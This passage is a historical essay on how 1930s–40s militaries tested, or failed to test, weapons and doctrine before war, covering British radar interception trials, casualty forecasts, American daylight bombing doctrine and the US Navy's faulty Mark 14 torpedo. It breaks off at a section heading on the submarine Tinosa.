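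Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, proposed a committee of scientists to look for better air defences. It became known as the Tizard Committee after its chairman, the chemist Henry Tizard. One idea it had to consider was a radio "death ray" that could stop an engine or kill a pilot. Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, whether this was possible. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would take far more power than anyone could produce. He also remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing radio reception, which suggested that reflected radio waves could reveal where an aircraft was.

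Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then in charge of RAF research and supply, wanted to see radio detection work before he paid for it. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* reports that a proposed grant of £10,000 depended on a successful test. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew near a powerful BBC transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver on the ground picked up the signal reflected from it. The test showed that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy to detect, but not that anyone could measure the position, height or number of aircraft. Dowding released the money anyway, and within the year Watson-Watt's team was detecting aircraft up to about 60 miles away, which gave about 18 minutes' warning of a plane flying at 200 miles an hour.

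The Air Ministry began to plan Chain Home, a line of coastal stations using radio direction finding, later called radar. In July 1936 Dowding, who had paid for the invention, became the first head of Fighter Command. He now had to build a defence around radar.

### The Biggin Hill trials

Early warning was useful only if somebody could tell the fighters where to go. A bomber moved more than three miles every minute, so a position was out of date by the time a pilot heard it. In July 1936 Tizard asked the Air Ministry for experiments on how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if they received its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast.

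The fullest account of the Biggin Hill trials is Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*. Her father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials for the Air Ministry and later replaced Dowding at Fighter Command, so her criticisms of Dowding should be read with some caution. The trials began on 5 August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, without any radar. In the first series the bombers flew a straight course agreed beforehand, from a known starting point and at a known height, so navigators in the operations room could work out the bombers' position at any moment and use it in place of radar reports. The fighters intercepted the bombers on 26 of 28 runs.

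This was much better information than radar would ever provide, but it let the RAF test separately whether people on the ground could steer a fighter to a moving target by radio. The organizers then let the bombers change course at will, which forced the navigators to keep working out new courses for the fighters, and some interceptions failed. As the fighters improved, the organizers also let the bombers change height and finally speed. Tizard noted in September that dead reckoning, which estimates an aircraft's position from its speed, heading and time in the air, became less accurate with every minute and turn, so controllers would also need radio bearings taken from the ground.

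The officers first thought that they needed a machine to calculate the fighter's course, but found that a practised eye did better. Tizard then suggested a simple rule. The controller imagined a straight line joining the fighter and the bomber. If the bomber's course made an angle θ with that line, the controller sent the fighter off at the same angle from the other end, so that the two courses met at the tip of an isosceles triangle. For aircraft a distance *d* apart, each had to fly

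*d* / (2 cos θ)

and, at equal speeds, they would arrive together. With 30 miles between them and an angle of 60 degrees, each flew 30 miles, which took ten minutes at 180 miles an hour. A faster fighter arrived early and could wait. If the bomber turned, the controller imagined a new triangle.

By April 1937 controllers had brought fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 trials (85%), even when it changed height, speed and course. With so few trials, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Getting within three miles was also easier than making an attack. The success rate fell to about 60% when bombers changed height or fighters arrived below them, because the fighters then had to manoeuvre into position. Purbeck Radar reports that the results still convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day.

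Radar had not yet been used in the trials, though the organizers hoped one station could help from July 1937. Chain Home did not begin a continuous watch until April 1939, five months before the war. If the RAF had waited for it, controllers and pilots would have had to learn their jobs in those five months. By starting early, the RAF also discovered what it would need from the equipment, including a way to keep track of its own fighters. The sector commander at Biggin Hill thought the trials gave pilots confidence, because they learned that controllers on the ground could guide them home in bad weather.

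An RAF history quoted by Campbell gives much of the credit to squadron and sector officers' freedom to work out problems for themselves. Dowding did not always like this freedom, and in December 1937 he complained that he had discovered the next programme of trials by chance and proposed to restrict their use of his radar stations. The Air Ministry replied that Biggin Hill's commander had drawn up the programme and that its staff had kept in close touch with Fighter Command. Tizard thought that intercepting foreign airliners on their way to Britain would be excellent practice for war, but recognized that doing it regularly would be politically unwise.

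### From radar station to pilot

The first attempt to demonstrate radar for air defence, in 1936, was "almost disastrous", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). On one occasion Dowding was watching the display for approaching bombers when he heard them pass overhead.

A year later, too much information had become the main difficulty. Three radar stations took part in Fighter Command's exercise of August 1937. Each had its own errors, so two stations could report a single formation in different places. Researchers at Bawdsey, the radar establishment on the Suffolk coast, therefore set up an experimental "filter room", where staff compared the reports and decided how many formations there really were. DeGering's *Radar Contact* quotes a report on the exercise which estimated that each sector (the area around a main fighter airfield)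 needed one position a minute for every raid. An operator relaying reports from five stations would have to pass them on five times as fast as any one station sent them, a problem that no improvement to the radar would have solved.

The filter room moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, north of London, in November 1938. Derek Wood, a historian of the Battle of Britain, followed a typical raid through the finished system in a lecture published by Probert and Cox (1991), in *The Battle Re-Thought*:

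1. A coastal radar station measured the raid's distance, position and height, and telephoned them to the filter room.
2. The filter room removed duplicates and obvious errors, and gave the raid a number that it kept for as long as it was over Britain.
3. The track went to Fighter Command's operations room and, at the same time, to the regional headquarters, called groups, which passed it on to their sectors. The group decided which sectors should send up squadrons.
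4. When the raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps took over. Its observers followed the raid from the ground, because the radar faced out to sea.
5. The sector controller steered the fighters towards the raid by radio until their leader saw the enemy, and the leader then took command. Automatic signals from the fighters showed the controller where they were.

Officers had practised the last step at Biggin Hill. Dowding also commanded the Observer Corps and the barrage balloons, and controlled the anti-aircraft guns, which Wood considers the key to the whole system. Everyone used the same map grid and plotting procedures, and practised them day and night. In an exercise in August 1939, British bombers returning from France played the enemy. Dowding reported that his forces had tracked and intercepted daylight raids "with ease and regularity".

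### The day battle and the night battle

The Luftwaffe, the German air force, began its main attack in the summer of 1940. Before the war the RAF had considered it excellent if 30% to 50% of fighter flights found the enemy, but during the battle an average of about 90% did. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that Fighter Command no longer had to keep aircraft on continuous patrol, which would have worn out its pilots and engines.

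The information was often wrong. On 15 August inexperienced radar operators in the north reported a raid of about 30 aircraft, but the fighters sent to meet it found more than 100. The group controller then sent squadrons from every airfield in the region, and they inflicted heavy losses. Bombing damaged several radar stations, but when Poling in Sussex went off the air, the RAF had a mobile set working nearby within about a day and a half. Wood considers the lack of an organized sea rescue service a worse omission. British fighter pilots also lacked the dinghies and marker dye that German fighter pilots carried, and many died as a result.

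Radar and good organization did not make victory certain in the Battle of Britain. Air Chief Marshal Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, who flew in the battle, later had to write a staff college exercise about it. He applied the usual factors and found that the Germans had to win. When he asked a senior officer what to do, he was told to "fudge it".

In September the Luftwaffe turned to bombing cities, mostly at night, and the system could do little to stop it. Watson-Watt had warned the Tizard Committee of this in February 1936, saying that successful detection by day would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. Tizard agreed, and that year Watson-Watt set up a small team to build a radar that a fighter could carry. But the RAF practised much less for night fighting than for day. When the Biggin Hill trials began, Dowding insisted on keeping searchlight experiments separate from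 them, and in April 1937 officers were still reluctant to attempt interceptions in the dark.

The measure of success used at Biggin Hill also depended on daylight. On a clear day, a pilot could usually see a formation from three miles away, but at night he might have to come within a few hundred yards. Night fighters needed their own radar for the last part of the approach and more precise ground radar that covered inland areas. The RAF did not have useful numbers of both until 1941. Campbell credits them with helping to end the night raids, although Germany was also moving its bombers east to invade the Soviet Union. She treats slow progress on night fighting as one reason for Dowding's removal in November 1940. More night trials would probably have revealed the problem sooner, but they could not have produced a working airborne radar by themselves.

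### Radar research in France

France had radar researchers too, among them Pierre David, but its armed forces never built a system comparable to Chain Home. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) attributes this to a failure to choose one line of development and connect it to existing ideas about how to fight. France spread its resources across scattered experiments, and researchers left for private companies. About three months before the war, French officers visited the filter room at Bentley Priory and attended courses on British radar, according to WW2 Today's *'Enemy Sighted'*. By then France had too little time to copy what the British had developed over several years.

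Britain had an important advantage because it could send radar reports into Ashmore's network of observers, telephones and plotting tables. France also had a harder problem, since it shared a land border with Germany and could not rely on seeing every raid approach over water. A better network would have helped the French air force in 1940 but probably would not have saved France, because the German army made the decisive attack.

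### The casualties that officials expected

Civil departments had to plan for casualties from bombing. In 1937 one government committee assumed that an attack would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That total corresponds to 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties per ton. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in air raids on Barcelona. The department responsible for air raid precautions then raised the assumed rate to 72 per ton.

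In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss describes what followed from these figures. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. A group of leading psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. His later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, describes a very different outcome.

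| | Official forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in 1940–41 |
| Most bombs on London in one day | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, according to German claims |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The British estimated that Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on Britain during the war. The 1937 forecast had therefore predicted six times as many casualties as occurred, from about half the weight of bombs.

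The precautions may explain part of the difference, since evacuation and shelters saved lives. Casualties per ton were also about a third lower at night than by day, but the original figure of 50 casualties per ton was close to the rate for night raids in 1917–18, so the change to night bombing explains little. Titmuss concludes that the gap is much too wide to explain on technical grounds. He blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on high explosive and an exaggerated view of German strength. By 1937 most senior civil officials did not know where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's estimates, so it worked out what they implied and planned accordingly.

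The forecasters also greatly underestimated homelessness. Bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941. Over the whole war, about 35 people lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily, for every civilian killed. A prewar committee had estimated how many houses bombs would destroy, but it was considering compensation for owners. Neither officials nor scientists properly worked out how many families would need somewhere to sleep, though Titmuss thinks they had enough information to do so.

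### The gas attacks that never came

Officials also prepared for poison gas, which Germany never dropped on Britain. In 1938 the air raid precautions department assumed that gas bombs would make up a quarter of the bombs by weight, although it was unsure whether Germany would use gas at all. By the end of 1937 Britain had made and stored 19.5 million filter containers for masks. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the department issued in 1935–36 dealt with some aspect of gas.

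The masks were reasonable insurance. Nobody could have made tens of millions of them after the first gas attack, and they worked. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in *ARP* (1938) that a good mask would protect its wearer in air containing one part in a thousand of phosgene, a concentration at which a single breath would probably kill someone without a mask. Masks may also have made a gas attack less attractive to Germany, which probably knew how well Britain had prepared, but this is impossible to demonstrate because Germany also had to consider British retaliation.

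The early emphasis on gas is harder to defend. Government chemists had studied defence against gas for years, so officials had plenty of advice to give about it. They knew little about high explosive and fire, largely because the government had refused to pay for the research. Dropping the gas programme might not have changed that refusal, but the amount of official advice on gas was a poor guide to its danger. The department handled the uncertainty better in 1938, when it told planners of every service not specifically concerned with gas to assume that attackers would use high explosive instead. Rescue parties and first aid posts planned on that basis would be useful whether or not Germany used gas.

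## American and British bombing doctrine rests on an untested assumption

The belief that bombers would always get through frightened British officials, but it was also an argument for building bombers. In the United States, which had no separate air force, a small group of Army airmen turned it into a detailed theory of how to win a war. They taught at the Air Corps Tactical School, first at Langley Field in Virginia and from 1931 at Maxwell Field in Alabama. The school's graduates later filled the staffs that planned the bombing of Germany and Japan.

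Greer (1955), in *The Development of Air Doctrine in the Army Air Arm, 1917-1941*, an official study based on Air Force records and interviews, traces the theory mainly to four instructors, Kenneth Walker, Harold George, Robert Webster and Donald Wilson. Their argument had four premises:

1. An industrial economy depends on a few vital points.
2. Bombers can find and hit those points by day.
3. Bombers flying in formation can defend themselves without fighters.
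4. The damage will make the enemy give up.

The plan could work only if all four assumptions were true. An officer who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and thought them independent, should have given the plan only a 41% chance of working. But they were not independent, because a crew under attack aims badly.

### Vital points and accurate bombs

Wilson had noticed that a whole railway could stop for lack of one ingredient in a lubricant, and he thought a national economy might have similar weaknesses. The instructors found their favourite example by accident. A flood had hit the Pittsburgh plant that was the only source of a specialized spring, and the propeller maker had run short. The Air Corps was therefore flying new aircraft to their bases, taking off the propellers, and sending these back to the factory so that crews could fly out more aircraft. Haywood Hansell, another instructor,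 recalled that the flood had crippled a large part of the American aircraft industry as effectively as bombing many factories would have.

The flood was a real example, but it came from American industry in peacetime. The school had no money for economists, so its instructors studied the United States and assumed that other industrial powers were much the same. Murray argues that the German economy had entirely different strengths and weaknesses. The flood showed how a shortage begins, but not how long it lasts once manufacturers draw on stocks, repair the plant or find another supplier. The instructors could have studied this cheaply by tracking the effects of fires, floods and strikes for a year or so.

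The evidence for accurate bombing was better. Air Corps observers saw impressive demonstrations of the Norden bombsight in 1931, and the four-engine B-17 flew in 1935. But practice bombing was a proxy for combat, and the physical conditions were different. Crews aimed at known targets in clear weather, and nobody shot at them. A bomb dropped from 25,000 feet takes about 40 seconds to fall, and if the aircraft is flying at 200 miles an hour, the bomb travels more than two miles forward in that time. An error of five degrees in the aircraft's direction at release moves the point of impact by about 1,000 feet. A crew can hold a steady course much more easily over a practice range than under attack.

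Ira Eaker, who commanded the Eighth Air Force in England in 1943, said after the war that this was why he had doubted the school's "pickle-barrel" accuracy. The Air Corps could have tested it by sending formations to unfamiliar targets in ordinary weather, having fighters make mock attacks, and photographing where the practice bombs fell.

No peacetime trial could have shown whether bomb damage would end a war. In November 1939 Major Muir Fairchild told students that bombing civilians was a poor method, partly because nobody knew how heavy an attack would break their morale. Japanese bombing seemed to have strengthened Chinese resistance. Fairchild preferred to attack industry, but nobody knew how much industrial damage would make a government surrender. Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* identifies this link between damage and surrender as a weakness in the school's thinking. Fairchild's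 best evidence was the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. He attributed this to German air power, but even if the threat of bombing did win those concessions, that is poor evidence of what bombing would achieve during a war.

### Bombers without escort

In 1930 the school still taught that bombers needed fighter escorts. Then bombers appeared that were nearly as fast as fighters. After exercises at Wright Field in Ohio in 1931, the chief umpire reportedly concluded that "it is impossible for fighters to intercept bombers." Two years later Lieutenant Colonel Henry Arnold tested P-26 fighters against B-12 bombers on the Pacific coast and judged the existing fighters inadequate by day and worthless at night.

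Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, answered Arnold's report with eight pages of criticism. He wrote that the P-26 was inferior to the latest foreign fighters, while the B-12 was the best bomber in the world. He also objected to the simulated warning network and to the tactics the rules imposed on the fighters. Chennault was defending his own branch, but his main point was sound. Learning that one fighter model had failed to catch one bomber model was of little use unless somebody also worked out what a fighter would need to succeed.

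Chennault then took part in exercises at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in 1933, three years before the RAF's trials at Biggin Hill. These exercises had a more complete network of ground observers, and even obsolescent fighters intercepted the bombers. He concluded that fighters could intercept bombers whenever they had timely information, and that bombers flying deep into enemy territory would therefore need an escort.

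The exercises also left out the fight that would follow an interception. Hansell later admitted that at the time "we had no power turrets, no .50-cal. defensive guns, no accurate gunners." Mock battles with cameras in place of guns would have given at least a rough idea of who was likely to hit whom.

Chennault left the Air Corps in 1937, but an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in October 1938 persuaded most observers that his warning network was practical, and the school began to teach it. Its instructors now accepted that American fighters could find enemy bombers, but still expected their own bombers to get past enemy fighters.

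### How the airmen explained away the evidence

American airmen dismissed the wars in Ethiopia, Spain and China as too small to test their theory. This was reasonable, since none involved a sustained campaign by heavy bombers against industry. But the same officers also cited foreign wars as support for the theory. Arnold told the Army War College in 1937 that Japan's air force was following the school's latest teaching. After Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, Wilson wrote that Hitler "is our greatest booster", although the German air force was mostly helping the army.

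German bombers failed over Britain in 1940. Carl Spaatz, an American observer in London, blamed their weak guns and their commanders' ignorance of strategic bombing. The RAF then tried a few B-17s on daylight raids, with poor results, and the air staff in Washington blamed the RAF for flying too high, in formations that were too small, with undertrained crews. Each explanation was plausible, and some were right. But with every failure explained this way, only successes counted as evidence about the theory of strategic bombing.

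The most direct warnings came from inside the Air Corps. In November 1939 Arnold, by then its chief, rejected the doctrine that fighters could not shoot down bombers in formation. He called for a thorough study, and a group of experienced fighter pilots estimated that day bombers might suffer 50 percent losses. In December, George, who had helped invent the theory, wrote in capital letters that American bombers could not defend themselves against American fighters. Major General Delos Emmons, who commanded the Army's main combat air force, agreed.

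These men had the authority to act on a bad result. They ordered better guns, armour and gunnery training but did not reconsider daylight bombing. Greer attributes this to "a faith" in precision bombing and in the firepower of formations, and Murray writes that by 1940 American air doctrine "had become dogma." The obvious alternative, bombing at night, would have made precision impossible. The airmen gave much less thought to building a fighter that could escort the bombers.

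They also had an institutional reason to defend the theory. If aircraft mainly helped the infantry, the Army had a good case for keeping control of them. A separate air force needed a mission it could carry out alone and that might decide a war. General John Pershing, who had led the American army in France, denied that an independent air force could win a war. Most senior officers agreed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003).

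Competition for money intensified the dispute. The Air Corps asked for 206 B-17s between October 1935 and June 1939, but when war broke out in Europe it had received only 14 four-engine aircraft of any kind. In June 1939 Wilson argued against building escort fighters, partly because every one would mean fewer bombers. The officers who judged the evidence therefore had a great deal to lose if bombers turned out to need protection, though this doesn't show that the airmen argued in bad faith.

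The dispute may have affected the B-17's design. National policy was defensive, so the Air Corps justified the aircraft largely as a way to find and attack ships far from the coast. Its designers relied on speed, range and altitude more than on guns because they did not expect many fighters out at sea. The Army later had to modify the B-17 for combat over Europe.

### What British cameras recorded

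The RAF had decided that it was losing too many aircraft in daylight raids, so it sent most of its bombers to Germany at night. Darkness hid the bombers from fighters but also made it hard for crews to see their targets. Crews still reported that their bombing was successful, and War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes these early reports as encouraging.

In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked for a check of bomber crews' claims. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared the claims with 633 photographs taken during raids in June and July. The Butt Report, finished in August, counted how many of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

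| Raids | Aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles. The figures also left out aircraft whose crews did not claim to have attacked.

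A night exercise with cameras over unfamiliar parts of Britain could have revealed the problem before the war. According to Fandom's *Butt Report*, many people in the RAF already knew that crews were failing to find their targets. If so, the Butt Report mattered mainly because it gave the Cabinet's advisers figures that did not depend on the crews' accounts.

Britain did not quickly correct the error after learning of it. A new radio navigation aid called Gee could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long, according to a Government of Canada history of the air war. In April 1942 the RAF sent 69 aircraft to bomb Cologne using Gee alone, and some of their bombs fell ten miles away. Britain adapted partly by bombing whole cities, which were larger targets.

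### Schweinfurt, August and October 1943

The Americans kept to precision bombing in daylight. The Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which most machines need, so it looked like an ideal vital point. On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force sent one force of B-17s there and another to an aircraft factory at Regensburg. The two forces were supposed to arrive together and divide the German fighters. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Regensburg/Schweinfurt, August 17, 1943* describes how fog delayed the Schweinfurt force, so German pilots could attack the Regensburg force, land to refuel and rearm, and then attack the Schweinfurt force.

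The Eighth returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October. Its P-47 fighter escort turned back near Aachen, on the German border. German fighters then attacked the bombers with rockets, heavy cannon and machine guns all the way to the target and back to the Channel. Between the two Schweinfurt raids, the Eighth had twice bombed the port of Emden under fighter escort. The table's figures come from "POINTBLANK", a chapter of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

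| Raid in 1943 | Fighter escort | Bombers sent | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August, Schweinfurt and Regensburg | Part of the way | 376 | 60 (16%) |
| 27 September, Emden | All the way | About 305 | 7 (2%) |
| 2 October, Emden | All the way | 349 | 2 (0.6%) |
| 14 October, Schweinfurt | Part of the way | 291 | 60 (21%) |

Of the 60 bombers lost in August, 24 came from the Schweinfurt force and 36 from the Regensburg force. In October another 17 bombers crashed in England or had to be scrapped, and 121 needed repairs, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday*. Crews normally had to complete 25 missions before they could go home. At October's rate of loss, about one crew in 300 would have completed them.

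The comparison with Emden exaggerates the value of escort, because Emden is on the coast and cloud hindered the German fighters there. But the difference is probably too large for geography and weather to explain all of it.

Fighters also reduced accuracy, as Eaker had expected. When 168 bombers attacked Wilhelmshaven on 11 June, German pilots flew straight at the leading aircraft during the bombing run, and none of the 417 tons of bombs hit the shipyard. In July only 12.7% of the Eighth's bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. By October, better training and more widely spaced formations had raised the share to 27.2%. Crews could bomb much more accurately when they surprised the defenders. At Marienburg in East Prussia, on 9 October, they flew unusually low, at 11,000 to 14,000 feet, and put 286 of 598 high-explosive bombs inside a factory's grounds.

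Accurate bombing did not always do lasting damage. In June 1943 the Eighth Air Force hit a plant at Hüls that had about 30% of Germany's capacity for synthetic rubber. The plant closed for a month and took another five to recover fully, and Germany's rubber reserves fell to about six weeks' supply. Hüls was therefore close to being a vital point. But Allied intelligence misjudged the situation there, the bombers made no further major attack on the plant, and its output peaked in March 1944. American investigators later estimated that three to five strong attacks would have put it out of action.

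The school had greatly underestimated how much bombing a war would take. On 17 August the Eighth dropped a record 724 tons. By the end of the war the Allies had dropped 1.36 million tons inside Germany, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Bombing contributed a great deal to Germany's defeat, but not in the way the school had predicted.

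### The fighters that went all the way

The Air Corps had long imagined an escort as a large aircraft with several gunners. Its first attempt, the Bell XFM-1, climbed slowly and handled badly. In 1943 the Eighth Air Force tried the YB-40, a B-17 with extra guns and armour, which could not keep up with the bombers it was meant to protect.

A cheaper solution was to hang a disposable fuel tank under an ordinary fighter. The pilot used this fuel first and dropped the tank when a fight began, which restored the aircraft's speed and agility. The internal fuel then had to last through the fight and the flight home. P-47s first carried such tanks on 28 July 1943, after nearly ten months of negotiation and experiment. These early tanks were made of paper and worked badly at high altitude, but they let the fighters fly about 30 miles deeper into Germany than before. Better tanks extended the escort's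 range to 340 miles by the end of August, which was enough to reach Emden but not Schweinfurt.

After the October raid, American commanders suspended attacks beyond the range of escort. The P-51 Mustang, whose low drag and large internal tanks gave it long range, began escorting bombers in December. The Eighth started a sustained campaign of deep raids in February 1944, after a pause of about four months. American commanders had taken ten years to correct the doctrine after Chennault reached his conclusion at Fort Knox.

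### How much the planners could have known

The planners have a serious defence. Most engineers thought the fuel needed to match a bomber's range would make a fighter too heavy and clumsy to fight. The official history notes that British experts and the Germans also thought a long-range fighter impossible. Nobody could fully test the doctrine without a hostile air force and an industrial country to bomb. In a column for HistoryNet, a historian withdrew some earlier criticism of the airmen, arguing that every major armed force entered the war with mistaken doctrine.

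Hansell offered a stranger defence. He thought that if the instructors had known about radar in 1935, they would have given up on deep daylight raids, so "our ignorance of radar was surely an asset." Greer replies that they would more probably have kept strategic bombing and added an escort. This seems right, and the instructors did not need radar to see that defenders could have warning of a raid, because Chennault had shown at Fort Knox that observers with telephones could report approaching bombers.

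The lack of a full trial is a much better excuse for the school's original theory than for the decisions that followed. Partial trials of accuracy and interception were affordable throughout the 1930s. From November 1939 the chief of the Air Corps believed that fighters could defeat unescorted bombers, and American crews did not begin bombing Europe until 1942. Greer found no sign that anyone seriously tried in those years to extend the range of single-seat fighters, although the P-38, designed to defend American territory, later proved easy to convert for long flights. The technical doubts were a good reason not to rely on a long-range single-seat fighter, but they did not justify leaving it untried while the Air Corps spent money on the XFM-1. The airmen could have developed it without giving up daylight bombing.

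## The American torpedo that passed its tests and failed in war

No peacetime trial could have shown how much bombing would make a country surrender, but a navy can test a torpedo by firing it at an old ship. Yet the US Navy entered the war in December 1941 with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had never fired with a live warhead at a real target. The Mark 14 ran too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and its contact trigger often failed on a square hit. Each fault hid the next, and the Navy took about 21 months to find and correct all three.

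The Mark 14 came from the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, which after 1923 designed, built and tested all the Navy's torpedoes. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, supervised the station from Washington. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to the Naval Submarine League.

Most torpedoes exploded when they struck the side of a ship, where warships carried their armour. The Mark 14's trigger, a secret device called the Mark 6 exploder, could also set off the warhead underneath the ship. A steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed below the hull, the change in the field produced a voltage in a coil, and this voltage released the firing pin. If the torpedo hit the side, the impact released the pin.

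In 1926 Newport fired two live torpedoes fitted with an early version of this exploder at an old submarine, the *L-8*. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. According to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's history of the war, the first shot sank the submarine. The Navy ran no more destructive tests of the magnetic exploder before the war. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 1% to 99%.

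The Bureau had one chance to go further when Admiral Pratt, who had "destroyed" the Panama Canal in a 1929 exercise, offered it an old destroyer as a target while he was Chief of Naval Operations. But he prohibited a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if it sank, so the Bureau declined. Thirty live shots would have cost $300,000, less than a thousandth of the Navy's annual budget at the time. The shortage of torpedoes was a slightly better excuse than the cost, but even at Newport's 1937 rate of about one and a half a day, thirty would have taken only about three weeks to make.

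### Running too deep

A torpedo measures its depth by the pressure of the surrounding water. Newport's designers had moved the Mark 14's pressure sensor to the tapering tail, near the rudders it controlled. The sensor was accurate in still water, but when the torpedo was moving, the water flowing past it lowered the pressure at the tail. The mechanism then reacted as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it downwards.

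The size of this effect depends on the square of the speed. For a torpedo moving at speed *v*, with *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the pressure of the flow equals that of a column of water of height

*v*² / 2*g*

At 45 knots, or 76 feet per second, the column of water is about 90 feet high. A sensor that misread the pressure by a tenth of that height would make the torpedo run nine feet too deep.

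Newport checked the depth of its practice runs with a recorder in the torpedo's nose. The recorder also measured pressure, and it sat where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the tail. So when a torpedo ran too deep, the recorder still showed the depth the engineers had set. They also occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which measured depth directly. But nets drifted in the current, so when the two measurements differed, the engineers believed the recorder.

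They were also testing a lighter torpedo than the one submarines would fire in war. For practice, crews replaced the warhead with a head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and could be reused. According to HistoryNet, the Bureau later added 115 pounds of explosive to the warhead without making the practice head heavier.

Fleet exercises did not reveal the error either. Crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target so that neither would be damaged, and nobody measured how far under they went. The one clear warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off Coronado, California, malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their noses from a seabed 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

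Once the war began, captains repeatedly reported torpedoes passing beneath their targets. Newport had found a four-foot depth error in October 1941 but did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring. The Bureau thought that four feet would matter little against a large ship and that the magnetic exploder would make up for the error.

Charles Lockwood, who had recently taken command of the American submarines in Western Australia, decided to measure for himself how deep the torpedoes ran. His staff bought 500 feet of net from a fisherman and hung it in Frenchman Bay, near Albany. They filled a practice head with calcium chloride solution, which made it as heavy as a warhead. On 20 June 1942 the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet. Two more shots the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep.

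The Bureau objected that Lockwood's practice head was shorter than a warhead and had upset the torpedo's balance. *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (Trotter, 2017) reports that he had it lengthened, and that on 18 July the *Saury* fired five more torpedoes, which all ran deep. Admiral Ernest King, by then Chief of Naval Operations, pressed the Bureau to repeat the trials. On 1 August it told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before Lockwood's first trial. After an 8,500-mile patrol, James Coe, the *Skipjack*'s captain, had complained that discovering the torpedoes' faults on patrol "seems to me to be an undesirable manner of gaining information".

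### Exploding too early

Crews could now correct for the error by setting a shallower depth. They hit more ships, but they also reported more torpedoes that exploded early or not at all. Until then, deep running could explain most failures. Early in 1942 the Bureau had recommended aiming ten feet below the keel, so a torpedo that ran ten feet too deep passed twenty feet below it, often too far for the magnetic exploder to work. At the correct depth, the torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field before it reached the hull and could explode as much as 50 feet short, which looked like a hit through a periscope.

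On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit but exploded too soon, and only one carrier was damaged, according to Cox (2017) in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

The Mark 6 failed partly because the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. The field points steeply downwards at Newport, where most of the testing happened, but runs almost level near the magnetic equator. The Mark 6 sensed changes in the horizontal part of the field. Where the field is steep, a ship disturbs this part most sharply and most nearly under its keel. The cruiser *Indianapolis* fired about a hundred shots near the equator, but with instruments and practice heads, so the Navy had not seen what a complete warhead would do there.

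Secrecy kept the people most likely to find the fault away from the exploder. Until 1941 the Bureau issued the fleet a substitute without the magnetic parts, and Newport kept the only manual locked in a safe, although Britain, Germany and Italy already had their own magnetic exploders. In 1939 a visiting physicist spent about a week at Newport, found four causes of early explosions, and reported that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections but did not test them adequately.

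Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's analysts put the figure at no more than 2%. Lockwood, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, also had reports of early explosions from decoded Japanese messages. On 24 June 1943, at Lockwood's request, Admiral Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic feature, though the Bureau's history dates the order a month later. Germany had switched off its own magnetic exploders by mid-1941.

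### The *Tinosa*, July 1943

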